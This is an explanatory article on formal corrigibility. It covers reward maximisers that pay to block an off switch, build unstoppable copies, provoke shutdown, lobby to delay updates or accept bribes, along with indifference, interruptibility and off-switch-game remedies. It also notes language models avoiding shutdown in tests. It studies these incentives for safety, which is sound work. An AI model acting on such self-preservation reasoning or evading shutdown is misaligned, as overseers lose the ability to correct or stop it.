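# Formal conditions under which optimal agents accept shutdown and defer to humans

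## Decision models, shutdown and why a reward maximiser may resist it

An artificial agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it and shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015). They also required that the agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. They wanted these properties because programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal perfectly at the first attempt and so will want to change it later. An agent that pursues the first version has reason to resist that change.

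Most formal work on the subject concerns optimal agents, which choose whatever course of action scores highest on a fixed measure. Such an agent evaluates shutdown by the same measure as any other event. The theorems state conditions under which the highest-scoring course is to leave the off switch working, wait for human approval or report truthfully. Their models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting for reward.

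### Markov decision processes, value and discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. At each step, the agent sees the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the expected reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

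The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it a can or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery and runs it flat, someone has to rescue it and the reward is −3. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

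The same chapter draws the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of what the agent can change at will. The robot's motors and the calculation of its reward are outside that boundary, even if the agent knows exactly how both work. An off switch and the people who might press it are also outside it. An MDP therefore treats tampering with the switch like any other action, such as driving to the charging station, that affects the agent's reward and the next state.

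To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. Adding the rewards up works if the task ends, but over an endless run the sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ. An agent that earns 1 at every step for ever then has a total of

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

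The value of a policy π in a state s, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in s and follows π, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) sets out. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Optimal values, written V\*, satisfy an equation that looks only one step ahead:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ].

In words, the best total reward the agent can get from its current state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest.

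In an MDP, the agent sees the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a simplification of the more general partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only observations that depend on a hidden state. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Because the agent cannot see the state, it acts on its belief, a probability for each possible state, and revises that belief as observations arrive. POMDPs matter for shutdown because humans and machines often have different information, including about whether the human is about to press the button.

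### Five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues work with a model of three moments. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, which may or may not amount to shutting down. The programmers have a utility function, a score for each complete course of events, that is their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want. They also have a second utility function that favours shutdown. The problem is to combine the two into one function U such that an agent maximising U meets five requirements:

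1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the programmers' original goal.

The first requirement is easy to meet in a simple machine. The problem becomes difficult when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking the programmers out of using it, or building a second machine without one. The third requirement is needed because even an agent that wants to be shut down could be dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that if such an agent cannot reach its button, it might do deliberate damage to make the programmers press it. The fifth rules out a trivial solution, since an agent that never does anything meets the other four.

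They knew of no function that met all five, and they saw a tension between the last two. Making every new subsystem obey shutdown commands takes time and effort, and an agent that pursues the original goal exactly as if there were no button will not spend either. The list does not specify how much it should spend. Later work has strengthened the doubt that such a function exists, with an impossibility result for single rewards, and has also changed the list. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems concern an agent's preferences between lifetimes of different length, reduced it to three conditions: shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the request, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a request, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to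 catastrophe. So "corrigible" has no single formal meaning, and a proof that an agent is corrigible shows only that it meets the conditions in the version used.

### A worked example: paying to block the button

Take an agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9. After the coming step a human will switch it off with probability 0.5, unless the agent pays a cost c now to block the button. If it gets past this one danger it runs for ever. An agent that is off earns nothing. As an MDP the situation looks like this:

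| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | Leave the button alone | 1 | Safe with probability 0.5, off with probability 0.5 |
| At risk | Block the button | 1 − c | Safe |
| Safe | Work | 1 | Safe |
| Off | None | 0 | Off |

The value of the safe state is 10, by the sum above, and the value of the off state is 0. The one-step equation gives the rest:

- Leaving the button alone is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.
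- Blocking it is worth 1 − c + 0.9 × 10 = 10 − c.

The optimal policy blocks whenever 10 − c exceeds 5.5, or c is below 4.5. When c is 3, the agent gives up three steps' worth of reward to disable its switch.

Nothing in the reward mentions survival. The agent could be sorting post. It blocks the button because being off means no more sorted post, and the same would hold for nearly any task that pays only while the agent runs. With reward r per step and shutdown probability p, the agent blocks whenever

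c < γ p r / (1 − γ).

The problem gets much worse as the agent becomes more patient. The threshold rises from 4.5 to 49.5 at γ = 0.99, but is only 0.5 at γ = 0.5.

If the agent instead loses 1 per step, because its task is to limit some unavoidable damage, it prefers to be shut down. Leaving the button alone is now worth −5.5 and certain shutdown after the coming step is worth −1, so the agent would give up as much as 4.5 in reward to guarantee shutdown. This violates the third requirement instead of the second. The fourth can fail by the same arithmetic as the second. Suppose the agent can give up c in reward to install a copy of itself that has no button and carries on the work if the original is shut down, and suppose the copy's output counts towards the agent's reward. The copy is then worth exactly as much to the agent as blocking the button, and if the agent installs it, the human can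 press a working button without stopping the work.

Uncertainty about the human's intentions changes the threshold below which the agent blocks the button, but doesn't remove the incentive to block it. Suppose the human has already decided whether to press, and the agent believes with probability b that the decision was to press. The agent then blocks if c is below 9b, which is 4.5 at b = 0.5. If it starts from that belief and gets a sensor that reads the human's decision correctly 80% of the time, a reading of "press" raises b to 0.8 and the threshold to 7.2, while the opposite reading lowers them to 0.2 and 1.8. With c = 3, the agent therefore blocks the button only when it has evidence that the human is about to use it, which is when the button is needed.

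The designer could penalise the agent for blocking shutdown. A penalty of 5 works in this example, but not if the agent finds a task with a reward of 2 per step, which raises the threshold to 9. The penalty also doesn't cover the copy on another machine unless the designer anticipated that too. Soares and colleagues object to penalties more generally. Penalising deception or blocking leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the agent has reason to search for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if one expects the search to fail, and prefer an agent without the incentive. In the example, the incentive is the gap between the reward of 10 for running and 0 for being off. Utility indifference, the first proposal of this kind, closes the gap by adjusting the reward for shutdown.

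### How general the incentive is

The example has one reward function, and a different one could make shutdown attractive. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fix the states and transitions of an MDP and prove a result about "most reward functions". They define "most" by counting the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. One option tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favour the first as favour the second. The theorem requires the futures open to the agent after one action to contain a copy of the futures open after the other, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set the better choice, swapping the rewards of the same pairs of states produces one that makes the larger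 set better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

An off state leads only to itself, so it offers about as few possible futures as a state can. Turner and colleagues show that, for any given state of this kind, optimal policies tend to end up elsewhere when agents maximise average reward over an endless run (the limiting case γ = 1). Suppose the agent can stay forever in the off state, room A or room B, and the rewards there are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The off state has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four. With a hundred rooms and all rewards different, shutdown is optimal in one in every 101 orders. Another version of the theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that are harder to find. The count also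 gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although designers do not choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers dispute how much these results imply about danger to people. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best value the agent can reach from it, averaged over reward functions and excluding the state's own reward. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state has power 1/2, while a state that offers a choice of two terminal states has power 2/3. From their results they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that avoiding shutdown does not by itself entail disempowering humans. Power in the theorem is the ability to achieve one's goals,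 whatever they are, and an agent may want that ability in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. An argument that such agents are dangerous also needs premises about what the agent wants and what it would sacrifice to get it.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem favours entering it. One can answer that a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same as being off, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents choose in general. This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the blocking example, which follows from a stated reward and doesn't depend on counting states. An agent that disables its off switch is also a problem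 for its designer even if it then merely goes on sorting post, so the stronger conclusion about disempowerment isn't needed.

These theorems all concern optimal policies, and a trained system need not follow one. Turner and Tadepalli note in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and they extend the analysis to other kinds of decision-maker. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this argument as a general warning against using results of this type to infer how trained systems behave.

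Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have any of the reward functions that fit everything it met in training. The agent then faces a new choice between shutting down and moving on to states it has never visited. When the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, swapping the off state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to turns any reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one under which shutdown is not optimal. Shutdown therefore becomes improbable when there are many such states. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it has never seen an albino. The argument therefore depends on how well training on familiar cases carries over to shutdown requests. In tests, some language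 models have avoided shutdown, though how often depends heavily on the model and on how clearly the instructions tell it to comply.

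## Cancelling the value of staying on

The agent in the blocking example disables its button because running is worth 10 to it and being off is worth nothing. A designer can close that gap by paying the agent for shutting down. Let θ be the payment it receives on reaching the off state. Leaving the button alone is then worth

1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × θ) = 5.5 + 0.45θ,

and making sure that the human presses is worth 1 + 0.9θ. Blocking at a cost c is still worth 10 − c.

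| Payment θ | Leave the button alone | Make the press certain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.55 | 9.1 | Blocks the button at any cost below 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent, and pays nothing either way |
| 11 | 10.45 | 10.9 | Causes a press at any cost below 0.45 |

In general, if running on is worth V, the payoff for shutdown is θ, and the human presses with probability p, the agent will give up as much as γp(V − θ) to prevent a press and as much as γ(1 − p)(θ − V) to guarantee one. Both incentives vanish only when θ equals V. Soares and colleagues prove the same for their model of three moments. The agent will sacrifice some value to make a press less likely if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and to make one more likely if the payoff is high enough. They add that a rough match between the payoff and the value of running on is enough when tampering requires a large sacrifice,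 but the match must be closer as that sacrifice shrinks.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends making shutdown worth more to an agent than staying on. The paper argues that if an agent whose goal is to be shut down works out how to escape human control, it will switch itself off instead of doing harm. It also argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. But an agent with this goal will press the button itself if given access to it, whereas the designer here wants the agent to keep working until someone decides otherwise.

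A fixed shutdown reward of 10 works only while continuing to run is worth 10. If the agent finds a task that yields 2 per step, V rises to 20 and the agent will again give up as much as 4.5 to block the button, as it did with no shutdown reward. If its task yields only 0.5 per step, V falls to 5 and the agent will give up as much as 2.25 to get itself shut down. The designer cannot know these values in advance, so the shutdown reward has to match the agent's own estimate of what it would earn by continuing.

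The timing of the agent's estimate also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Ryan Carey, considers a payment equal to the value the agent expects from continuing, estimated once it has reached the state where the human can press the button. Suppose work beyond that state is worth 6, and another route with no button leads to work worth 10. A payment of 6 makes the agent indifferent to the press, but it still takes the other route.

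### Utility indifference as a formula

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. Setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection would remove the AI's reason to seize the detonator. But this would require knowing the utility of defection, and anyone who knew that would do better to set it to zero. Armstrong's formula does not require this knowledge.

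Take a chance event X with outcomes 1 and 0, and arrange for outcome 1 to set off the explosives. Let E be a set of possible worlds with the same history up to X. It splits into E₁, where X comes out as 1, and E₀, where it comes out as 0. Write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the average utility in each part under the AI's original utility function u. The new function v is the same as u, except that in every world ω in E₁

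v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). The AI therefore expects the same utility whatever the outcome of X, and the probability of X no longer affects its decisions before the event. In the blocking example, with shutdown as outcome 1, U(E₁) is 0 and U(E₀) is 10, so the formula gives the compensation of 10.

Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement for X, because its probability stays fixed and the AI can never become certain of the result. If the AI worked out that one outcome was impossible, the formula would average over worlds of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

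Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a button that the agent's own behaviour may affect. Write a₁ and a₂ for the agent's two actions, o for what it observes in between, U_N for the programmers' original goal and U_S for the one that favours shutdown. The combined function is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

with the correction

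f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The proof has two steps. After a press, f(a₁) is a constant that the second action cannot change, so the agent chooses whatever is best under U_S and shuts down. Before the press, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) in the case where somebody presses, and by the definition of f this equals E[U_N | no press; a₁]. That is also what it expects if nobody presses. So whatever the chance of a press,

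E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The agent picks its first action as an agent with the original goal would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. In the blocking example, leaving the button alone scores 10 and blocking scores 10 − c, so blocking is worse for any positive c.

### What the agent ignores

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as one aim of this research that the AI should want to keep the switch, even when it can modify itself. The formula above does not make it want this. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey a shutdown command lowers U_N by 0.01, and that U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running. If the agent skips the work, U_S after a press falls by 1,000, but the correction f rises by the same amount. The agent therefore gains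 0.01 by leaving the machines uncontrollable. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the damage.

Planning as if nobody will press the shutdown button also gives an agent a reason to have it pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so by the formula this plan is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails. The same reasoning leads it to accept wild gambles, provided it can arrange a press for every outcome except the best one. If it cannot reach the button, it can provoke people into pressing it by doing damage after each loss. And if people tend to shut it down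 after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change that tendency.

The agent neglects the machines because f repays it for whatever it loses under U_S, and it builds the arm because it treats "nobody presses" as evidence about the coin. A variant called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, drops f and has the agent imagine that an outside hand sets the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write its objective as

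E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" marks a setting imposed from outside. An imposed setting reveals nothing about the coin, so the arm adds nothing to the 5 and any building cost rules it out. On the building site, the second term charges the full 1,000 for machines that ignore shutdown, and the agent spends the 0.01. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent obeys if obedience is possible at all, whereas their theorem for utility indifference must assume that the agent's first action has left it able to obey. Both theorems also assume that an indifferent agent will leave the human giving the right instructions. Neither method provides a reason to keep the human informed. If a fault report would lead to a press and takes any effort to write, an indifferent agent has no reason to write it.

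### Interruptions during learning

These constructions adjust the goal of an agent that already knows how its world works. When an agent is still learning, human intervention also changes the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to switch off the robot and carry it inside, so the robot earns 0. The robot learns that going out often earns nothing and becomes more inclined to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

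Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Let h be the history so far, π the policy the agent is learning, and π_INT the policy it must follow when interrupted, such as "stop moving". A function I(h) between 0 and 1 indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal. The agent then takes action a with probability

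λₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − λₜ I(h)) π(a | h),

where λₜ, also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of interruption at step t. Neither I nor λₜ describes how likely a human is to press. They determine whether a press takes effect, and they belong to the agent's design.

A policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some sequence λₜ rising to 1 under which the gap in value between this policy and the best policy for a world without further interruptions shrinks to zero. The gap is measured from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

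The policy that is optimal without interruptions meets this definition immediately, but the policy that earns the most reward given the interruptions may not. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or earn 1 by moving to the second. The second state gives 1 per step, but an interruption there forces an action that gives 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it, and its value remains 0.2 below the optimum without interruptions.

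Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, each moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which assumes the best possible next action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next.

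When an operator forces the next action, Q-learning's target stays the same, so in the two-state world its estimate for moving still converges to 2. Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so Sarsa learns values that reflect the interruptions and avoids the second state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action a′ in Sarsa's target from the agent's own policy during an interruption, even though the agent takes the forced action. They prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa are both safely interruptible in the strong sense, given a finite MDP in which every state remains reachable, bounded rewards and suitable learning rates.

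The proof also limits how often interruptions may succeed. Q-learning finds the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and an operator who always intervened in the same state would prevent that. One sufficient schedule sets λ to 1 − k/√n on the nth visit to a state, with k between 0 and 1, while the agent's rate of random exploration falls in proportion to 1/√n. With k = 1, a press takes effect 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000, but never on the first visit. With k = 0.1, it takes effect 90% of the time even on the first visit. In both cases, the guarantee requires a button that sometimes fails, and it fails most often early on, when the agent is least competent.

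Because the theorem requires endless visits, it covers pauses and takeovers but not a final shutdown, after which the agent visits nothing. Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker version of the property to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether methods that search directly among policies can have it. They assume throughout that the operator has written a correct reward function, so the interruptions are meant to protect the robot and its surroundings while it learns, not to correct its goal.

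### Holtman's balancing term

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, again considers agents that know their world and extends the compensation to a long sequence of decisions. His example is an agent that manages a car factory. Its first reward function, R_N, gives 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides against petrol cars and presses a button that switches the agent to R_S, which gives −2 for each petrol car. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use its remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

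Without compensation the agent lobbies for delay. Holtman's simulations reproduce the three rows of the payment table: with the reward for an electric car after the press set at 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press, at 2.5 for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it doesn't lobby. He credits Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, with the insight that the agent can compute the right amount itself at the moment of the press. In Holtman's version it receives a one-off balancing term in the world state x where the press occurs:

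f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

V_N(x) is what an agent would earn from x if it kept R_N for ever, and V_S(x) is what it would earn with R_S. If the factory ran for ever with γ = 0.9, ten petrol cars a step would be worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 and ten electric cars 100. The balancing term is then 200 − 100 = 100, so a press leaves the agent with 100 + 100 = 200, the same as without a press.

The proof follows the same lines. At the press, f(x) doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so from then on the agent acts exactly like one with R_S. The press state is worth V_S(x) + V_N(x) − V_S(x) = V_N(x). Working backwards, we find that every earlier state has the value it would have if the button did nothing, so before the press the agent acts exactly like one with R_N. Because Holtman compares values from the press onwards, without assuming that nobody pressed, the agent no longer has an incentive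 to use the coin trick. In his simulation of a double-or-nothing bet, the agent of Soares and colleagues gambles even with a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's gambles only when the chance is at least 50%. At that point it still builds the arm if the arm is free.

Holtman assumes an agent that knows the probability of every outcome and searches all possible futures. He places its reward function inside the modelled world, where the agent or anyone else might alter it. The proof needs three conditions:

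- One of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function unaltered.
- The rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent currently holds.
- The rest of the world does not react to which one it holds.

The first condition fails in a hostile world. When a visitor offers petrol cars in return for deleting the balancing term, the simulated agent refuses four cars but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but a large penalty also makes the agent easy to blackmail by threatening to change its reward function.

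The formula also shows which kinds of tampering the agent avoids. Suppose each of the following would reduce R_S earnings by 40 wherever it takes effect.

| Before the press, the agent | Earnings after the press | Balancing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing unusual | 100 | 200 − 100 | 200 |
| Builds a machine that ignores shutdown | 60 | 200 − 60 | 200 |
| Corrupts its own copy of R_S | 60 | 200 − 100 | 160 |
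| Builds a device that sabotages any agent holding R_S alone | 100 | 200 − 60 | 240 |

The uncontrollable machine lowers both the earnings and the amount subtracted, so the agent is indifferent to it, as it was on the building site. Corrupting R_S lowers only the earnings, because the subtracted term is calculated for an agent whose copy of R_S is intact. Holtman proves that the agent therefore protects its shutdown goal whenever a press is possible, which the earlier construction did not achieve. The device in the last row raises the balancing term by harming only the imaginary agent in the subtraction, not the real agent, which holds the combined reward function. An agent that can build such a device also lobbies for an early press to receive the balancing term sooner. The third condition excludes the device, and a revised balancing term removes the need for that condition.

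Holtman concludes that, with some additions, his agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues. His proofs establish the first and the fifth, and for the other three he relies on simulations and design advice. The agent must lose something by pressing or disabling the button, since a side effect of 1% more cars is enough to make it do either. To discourage uncontrollable machines, he adds a large penalty to R_N whenever V_S falls below a set minimum. This works for a second assembly line that builds petrol cars, but not for one that builds only petrol engines, because R_S counts finished cars. For such cases he relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want helpers they can stop and redirect.

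Like its predecessors, the agent plans as if the button did nothing. Just before the button is pressed, it will halt production to build a petrol-car production line that it never uses. Without the added penalty, it won't give up making even one car to save the electric-car equipment it is about to need. A follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an office that keeps awarding subsidies under a discredited policy until the rules change.

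The follow-up replaces the button with a terminal through which people can update the agent's reward function, and it contains a case where the agent is less corrigible than Holtman wanted. In this case, if the factory kept building petrol cars for about three steps after an update, people would conclude that the terminal was broken and wreck the petrol-car equipment. This never happens, because the real agent obeys the update. But the real agent plans by V_N, which describes an agent that ignores the update and so provokes the attack. This gives the real agent a reason to delay the update. In the simulations it lobbies for delay when each act of lobbying delays the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. Below that range, lobbying is too weak to be worth the lost cars. From 1 step upwards, all the lobbying moves into the imagined future, where the disobedient agent uses it to hold off the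 attack, and the real agent leaves the update alone. The agent satisfies the theorem at every level of lobbying power, but the theorem guarantees only that it acts like an agent whose goal will never change, and in this world such an agent has its own reasons to care when people use the terminal.

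## Deferring because the human knows better: the off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason either to block its off switch or to keep it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the agent a reason to keep it working. The agent in this paper wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure what that is, so it can learn from the human's decision to press the switch.

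The agent has a plan, such as booking a hotel for the human, and chooses one of three moves. Let U be the plan's value to the human, with zero for nothing happening. Agent and human receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Payoff if the human would approve | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Wait for the human | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

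The human knows U, while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent is corrigible in this game if waiting for the human scores at least as high as acting without asking and as switching itself off. Disabling the switch counts as acting without asking. The game covers one decision by one agent, and its results change when each side has private information or several agents interact.

In an MDP, an optimal agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible functions were the true one, so its uncertainty makes no difference. An off switch makes the uncertainty matter only if the human's use of it depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, so that the plan went ahead with probability p whatever its value, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and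 colleagues compare this case to the indifference results.

### Why waiting is never worse

Suppose the human makes no mistakes, and so approves the plan when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting then pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U, the payoff for acting, and at least 0, the payoff for switching off. The same must hold on average:

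E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting beats acting by E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm the human prevents. It beats switching off by E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit the human lets through. The agent therefore strictly prefers waiting to both alternatives exactly when it thinks U could be negative and could be positive, each with nonzero probability. Acting is as good as waiting if the agent is sure the plan can do no harm, and switching off is as good as waiting if it is sure the plan can do no good.

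Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4 for some plan. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan whenever U is negative. This agent would therefore give up as much as 4.8 to keep its off switch, whereas the agent in the first worked example would give up reward to block its button.

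### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e.

This is at least 1.2 as long as e is at most 4/9, or about 44%. Above that, the agent acts without asking. How much error it tolerates depends heavily on how sure it already is:

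| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect human | Agent waits while e is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −5.4 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

In the first row the alternative to waiting is to switch off, since acting has a negative value.

For a general rule, let π(U) be the probability that the human approves a plan of value U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait, Δ, as the value of waiting minus that of the better alternative, and show that

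Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[U π(U)] }.

The first term compares waiting with acting and depends only on the plans the human would block. The second compares waiting with switching off and depends only on the plans the human would approve. So the agent waits if it estimates that, on average, the plans the human blocks are bad and the plans the human approves are good. This means it defers exactly when it would follow the human's answer even if it were free to ignore it.

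Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the agent's choice to five numbers. These are the probability p that the plan is good, the average value g of a good plan, the average value b of a bad one (a negative number), and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human judges a good or a bad plan correctly. Acting is worth pg + (1 − p)b, and waiting is worth

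p r₊ g + (1 − p)(1 − r₋) b.

The agent prefers acting to waiting when

p(1 − r₊)g + (1 − p)r₋b > 0,

which means that the human's wrong refusals cost more than the right ones save. The two kinds of mistake therefore have different effects. In the running example, acting is better than switching off, so only wrong refusals can make the agent bypass the human. If the human never approves a bad plan, the agent keeps asking until the human rejects more than 80% of the good ones. If the human approves every good plan, the agent never gains by bypassing them, even if they approve every bad plan as well. Such a human gives no protection, and a later section takes up how vigilant the human has to be.

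To get this result, Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who may err as one who has either the right utility function or its exact opposite. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. But with only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one, so the calculation is still correct.

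A more serious problem is that the theorem fails for some patterns of error, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as valid for all of them. Suppose that good plans are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and that the human wrongly rejects half of the plans worth 1 and none of those worth 19. The average good plan is worth 10 and the human gets 75% of them right, so the theorem's formula gives waiting a value of 7.5 per good plan. The true value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.75. The five numbers are enough if the error rate for good plans doesn't depend on the size of the gain and the error rate for bad plans doesn't depend on the size of the loss. The formula for Δ doesn't require this condition.

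### An exact threshold for normal beliefs

People are more likely to misjudge a plan that hardly matters than one that matters a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the approval probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures the human's irrationality. As β approaches zero the human stops making mistakes, and as it grows the answers approach coin tosses. With β = 2, the human approves a plan worth 2 about 73% of the time and one worth 10 more than 99% of the time.

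Suppose also that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if overruling were random, and the first is what it gains because the human's answer depends on U. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this into an exact threshold. The agent defers if and only if

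|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 4 and β = 2, the threshold is 16/4 = 4. An agent that expects the plan to be worth 3 asks first, one that expects 5 goes ahead, and one that expects −5 switches itself off. Halving σ to 2 lowers the threshold to 1, while doubling β to 4 instead lowers it only to 2.

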